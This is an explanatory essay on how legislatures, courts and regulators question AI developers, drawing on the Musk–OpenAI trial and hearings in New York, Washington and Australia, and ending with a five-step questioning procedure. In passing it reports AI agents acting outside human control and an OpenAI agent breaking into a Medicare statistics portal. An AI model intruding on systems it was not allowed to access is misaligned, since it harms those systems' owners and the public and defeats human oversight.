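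Expert witnesses can be asked to judge hypotheticals, and their answers are easy to mistake for evidence of what happened. Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned $300,000–$375,000. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, but his answer does not help to show that Altman did it. Two other law professors testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm.

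On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years to bring claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

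The jury never reached the question of whether Altman had betrayed the mission, so the verdict neither clears nor condemns him. The evidence may be more useful than the verdict. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) mentions hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. Most of this material dates from long before the trial.

A newer lawsuit could produce testimony about safety itself. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over attacks and other incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a San Francisco court to order changes. If the case goes ahead, the groups' lawyers could demand test records and question the people who ran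 the tests. The groups will first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, as California's unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs.

### The New York City Council hearing

A legislature can question a company without a lawsuit. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from AI developers and former insiders for nearly ten hours. Meta had agreed to take part, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Speaker Julie Menin in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

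SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, did not attend the hearing despite a subpoena. It wrote in a letter that it wanted to work with the city, CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported. The council then announced that it would ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, and two days later the company agreed to testify.

The wording of the summons may have helped SpaceXAI avoid sending a decision-maker. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reports that the council had called for Musk or another representative of the AI business. The company chose Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs director, who testified by video on 16 October.

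Castillo Madrid avoided questions about the dismissal of Devin Kim, an early employee who had told the council that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* (2026) reports that Menin found Castillo Madrid's testimony not credible, partly because Menin had got Grok, the company's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of her own face within seconds. The images show what Grok would do, but not who decided to allow it. To establish that, the council would need the internal rule Kim described or testimony from the manager who wrote it.

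Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was the best-known former insider at the October hearing. He resigned from Anthropic in September and warned on social media that AI companies were "gambling" with human lives. Days later Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSAT. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so he probably did not gain financially from leaving when he did.

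Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. This is a forecast, so testifying under oath shows only that he believes it. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore", which he was in a position to see. The council could test this claim by asking each company for its code-review records.

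Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon, gave an account that would be easier to follow up. He had sent 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, who then led the laboratory. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports Turner's testimony that the two had not finished evaluating the proposal when Google signed. Turner knows first-hand what he sent but may know only from others what happened to it next, so the council could ask Dafoe and Larter and request their notes.

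Turner and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, while Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo is still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined OpenAI, so the subpoena may have given him some protection.

### Representatives and decision-makers

OpenAI's witness in New York was Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. When the council asked about the dismissal of three safety researchers, she said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether OpenAI had fired them for sharing information. She then said the company had strong policies against retaliation, as the Wall Street Journal's Dugan reported.

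Dwyer's answer may have been honest, but the council learned almost nothing from it about the dismissals. The natural follow-up was to ask who had made the decision. If she did not know, the council could have asked OpenAI to supply the name in writing.

A representative tells outsiders what the company has authorised her to say, while a decision-maker can explain what she knew, which advice she rejected and why. Some witnesses can do some of both. Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, so he could describe the tests from experience even if someone else approved the releases.

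Menin asked the four companies to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal or outside test, according to EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. Breaking such a promise later would not normally be perjury unless the witness never intended to keep it. A policy executive who makes the promise may also have no authority over the person who approves releases.

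Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure offers a partial remedy. A lawyer can list topics for a deposition, and the company must send someone who can testify to what it knows or can reasonably find out. The representative could not simply say that she had no part in the dismissals, because the company would have had to prepare her from its files, and perhaps by speaking to former staff.

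Even a well-prepared representative cannot reliably explain another person's motives. If the dispute is about why an executive dismissed someone, lawyers need to question the executive. Courts sometimes excuse the most senior executives from testifying unless they know something that others do not, so a document showing that the executive made the decision helps.

### Former insiders in Washington, executives in Sydney

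In September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee instead heard from four people outside the current management of any AI developer: Toner, William Saunders (formerly of OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and David Evan Harris (formerly of Meta). Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

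His claim was specific enough to check with a security audit. But no current OpenAI executive testified alongside him, so the senators could not immediately ask the company who had known about the weaknesses or when it fixed them.

In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned serving executives, after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, in June. The committee called Altman and Amodei, but neither was going to attend, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). A parliament usually cannot force someone in another country to appear.

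OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew to Sydney and apologised. The headline of Pearlman (2026), *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, refers to Altman's absence, but the committee questioned Kwon in public and parliament put video of the hearing on YouTube. Kwon took no questions from the reporters waiting outside.

Kwon said OpenAI had told the government so late because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, he replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The words "I think people" suggest that he was describing the reasoning of other employees,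 who could have given better evidence of it.

On 23 November, seven weeks after the hearing, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, at least 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

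The documents show that the government's own handling added to the delay, which the committee could not have learned from OpenAI alone. They also suggest it would be better to ask Kwon what OpenAI learned between 12 August and 10 September that it needed to know before sending an email. The answer should be in OpenAI's internal messages, which the minister did not have.

### A procedure for questioning a developer

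A committee, regulator or lawyer could work in this order:

1. **Secure the documents.** Tell the company to preserve its records the day the question arises, including messages on personal phones and disappearing-message apps. Ask for the decision record, the test reports, the dissent and a list of anything the company withholds. The Australian committee would have been able to question Kwon more closely if it had seen the timeline first.
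2. **Identify the decision-maker.** Ask the company in writing who approved the decision, who advised on it and who could have stopped it. A subpoena should then name that person. If the company also sends a representative, give her the topics in advance and ask her to consult the people involved.
3. **Call former staff with direct knowledge.** Ask each witness whether she saw an event, heard about it from someone who did, or worked it out for herself. Offer a subpoena if she is worried about a confidentiality agreement, and a closed session if her answer would reveal a trade secret or a way to defeat a safeguard.
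4. **Demand written follow-up.** Read out every unanswered question before the hearing ends and set a date for the reply. A named executive should sign it. In New York, the first question on that list could have been who dismissed the three researchers.
5. **Record refusals.** Publish each question that a witness would not answer and the reason she gave. "I don't know" should stay separate from "I won't say" and from a claim of privilege, because each calls for a different next step.

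Getting the documents before interviewing witnesses matters most when a company has something to hide. If the interviews come first, witnesses may have time to agree on an account before anyone can compare it with the documents. But a committee that waits for every document may wait for years, so it should set a deadline and then start the interviews with the documents it has.

### Memory, interests and enforcement

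Documents are especially useful when witnesses have forgotten the details. Campbell's testimony came more than three years after the India test. Piedmont Exedra reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband its Superalignment team, although Fortune had reported the dissolution in May 2024. Either Campbell or the reporter may have conflated two events, and the transcript would show which of them did. A questioner should ask a witness what she remembers before showing her a document, because she may otherwise repeat its contents and believe she remembers them.

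Nearly every useful witness has an interest in the outcome. Musk owned a competitor, Schizer was working for a fee, and Dwyer and Kwon worked for the company under scrutiny. Excluding them all would leave almost nobody to question. It is better to ask each witness in public about money, jobs and grievances, then look for support for their testimony in a document or from someone with the opposite interest.

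Subpoenas can also burden critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit that had supported SB 53, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him in Musk's case. He said the subpoena asked for his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism, and a defendant is entitled to investigate that. But a former employee may stop talking to a nonprofit if a company can obtain her messages by subpoena. Judges can narrow such demands, and a court examining an AI developer should protect confidential reports about safety.

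Weak enforcement is the hardest problem to solve. The 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October had no power to compel a reply, because that power belongs to the House and its committees. Under New York's general rule, the penalty for disobeying a subpoena issued outside a court is up to $50 plus damages. A judge may then order compliance, and a company worth billions has more reason to fear that order because disobeying it can be contempt of court. The council's threat to seek such an order brought SpaceXAI to a hearing within two weeks, but its witness was uninformative.

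Even a lawsuit can be slow. More than 20 months passed between Musk's federal complaint and the trial. But if a company deliberately destroys electronic messages to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company, which a city council cannot do. If a company refuses to answer a council's question, the council can send the transcript to an attorney general who is already investigating and who can ask the same question and seek a court order to compel an answer.
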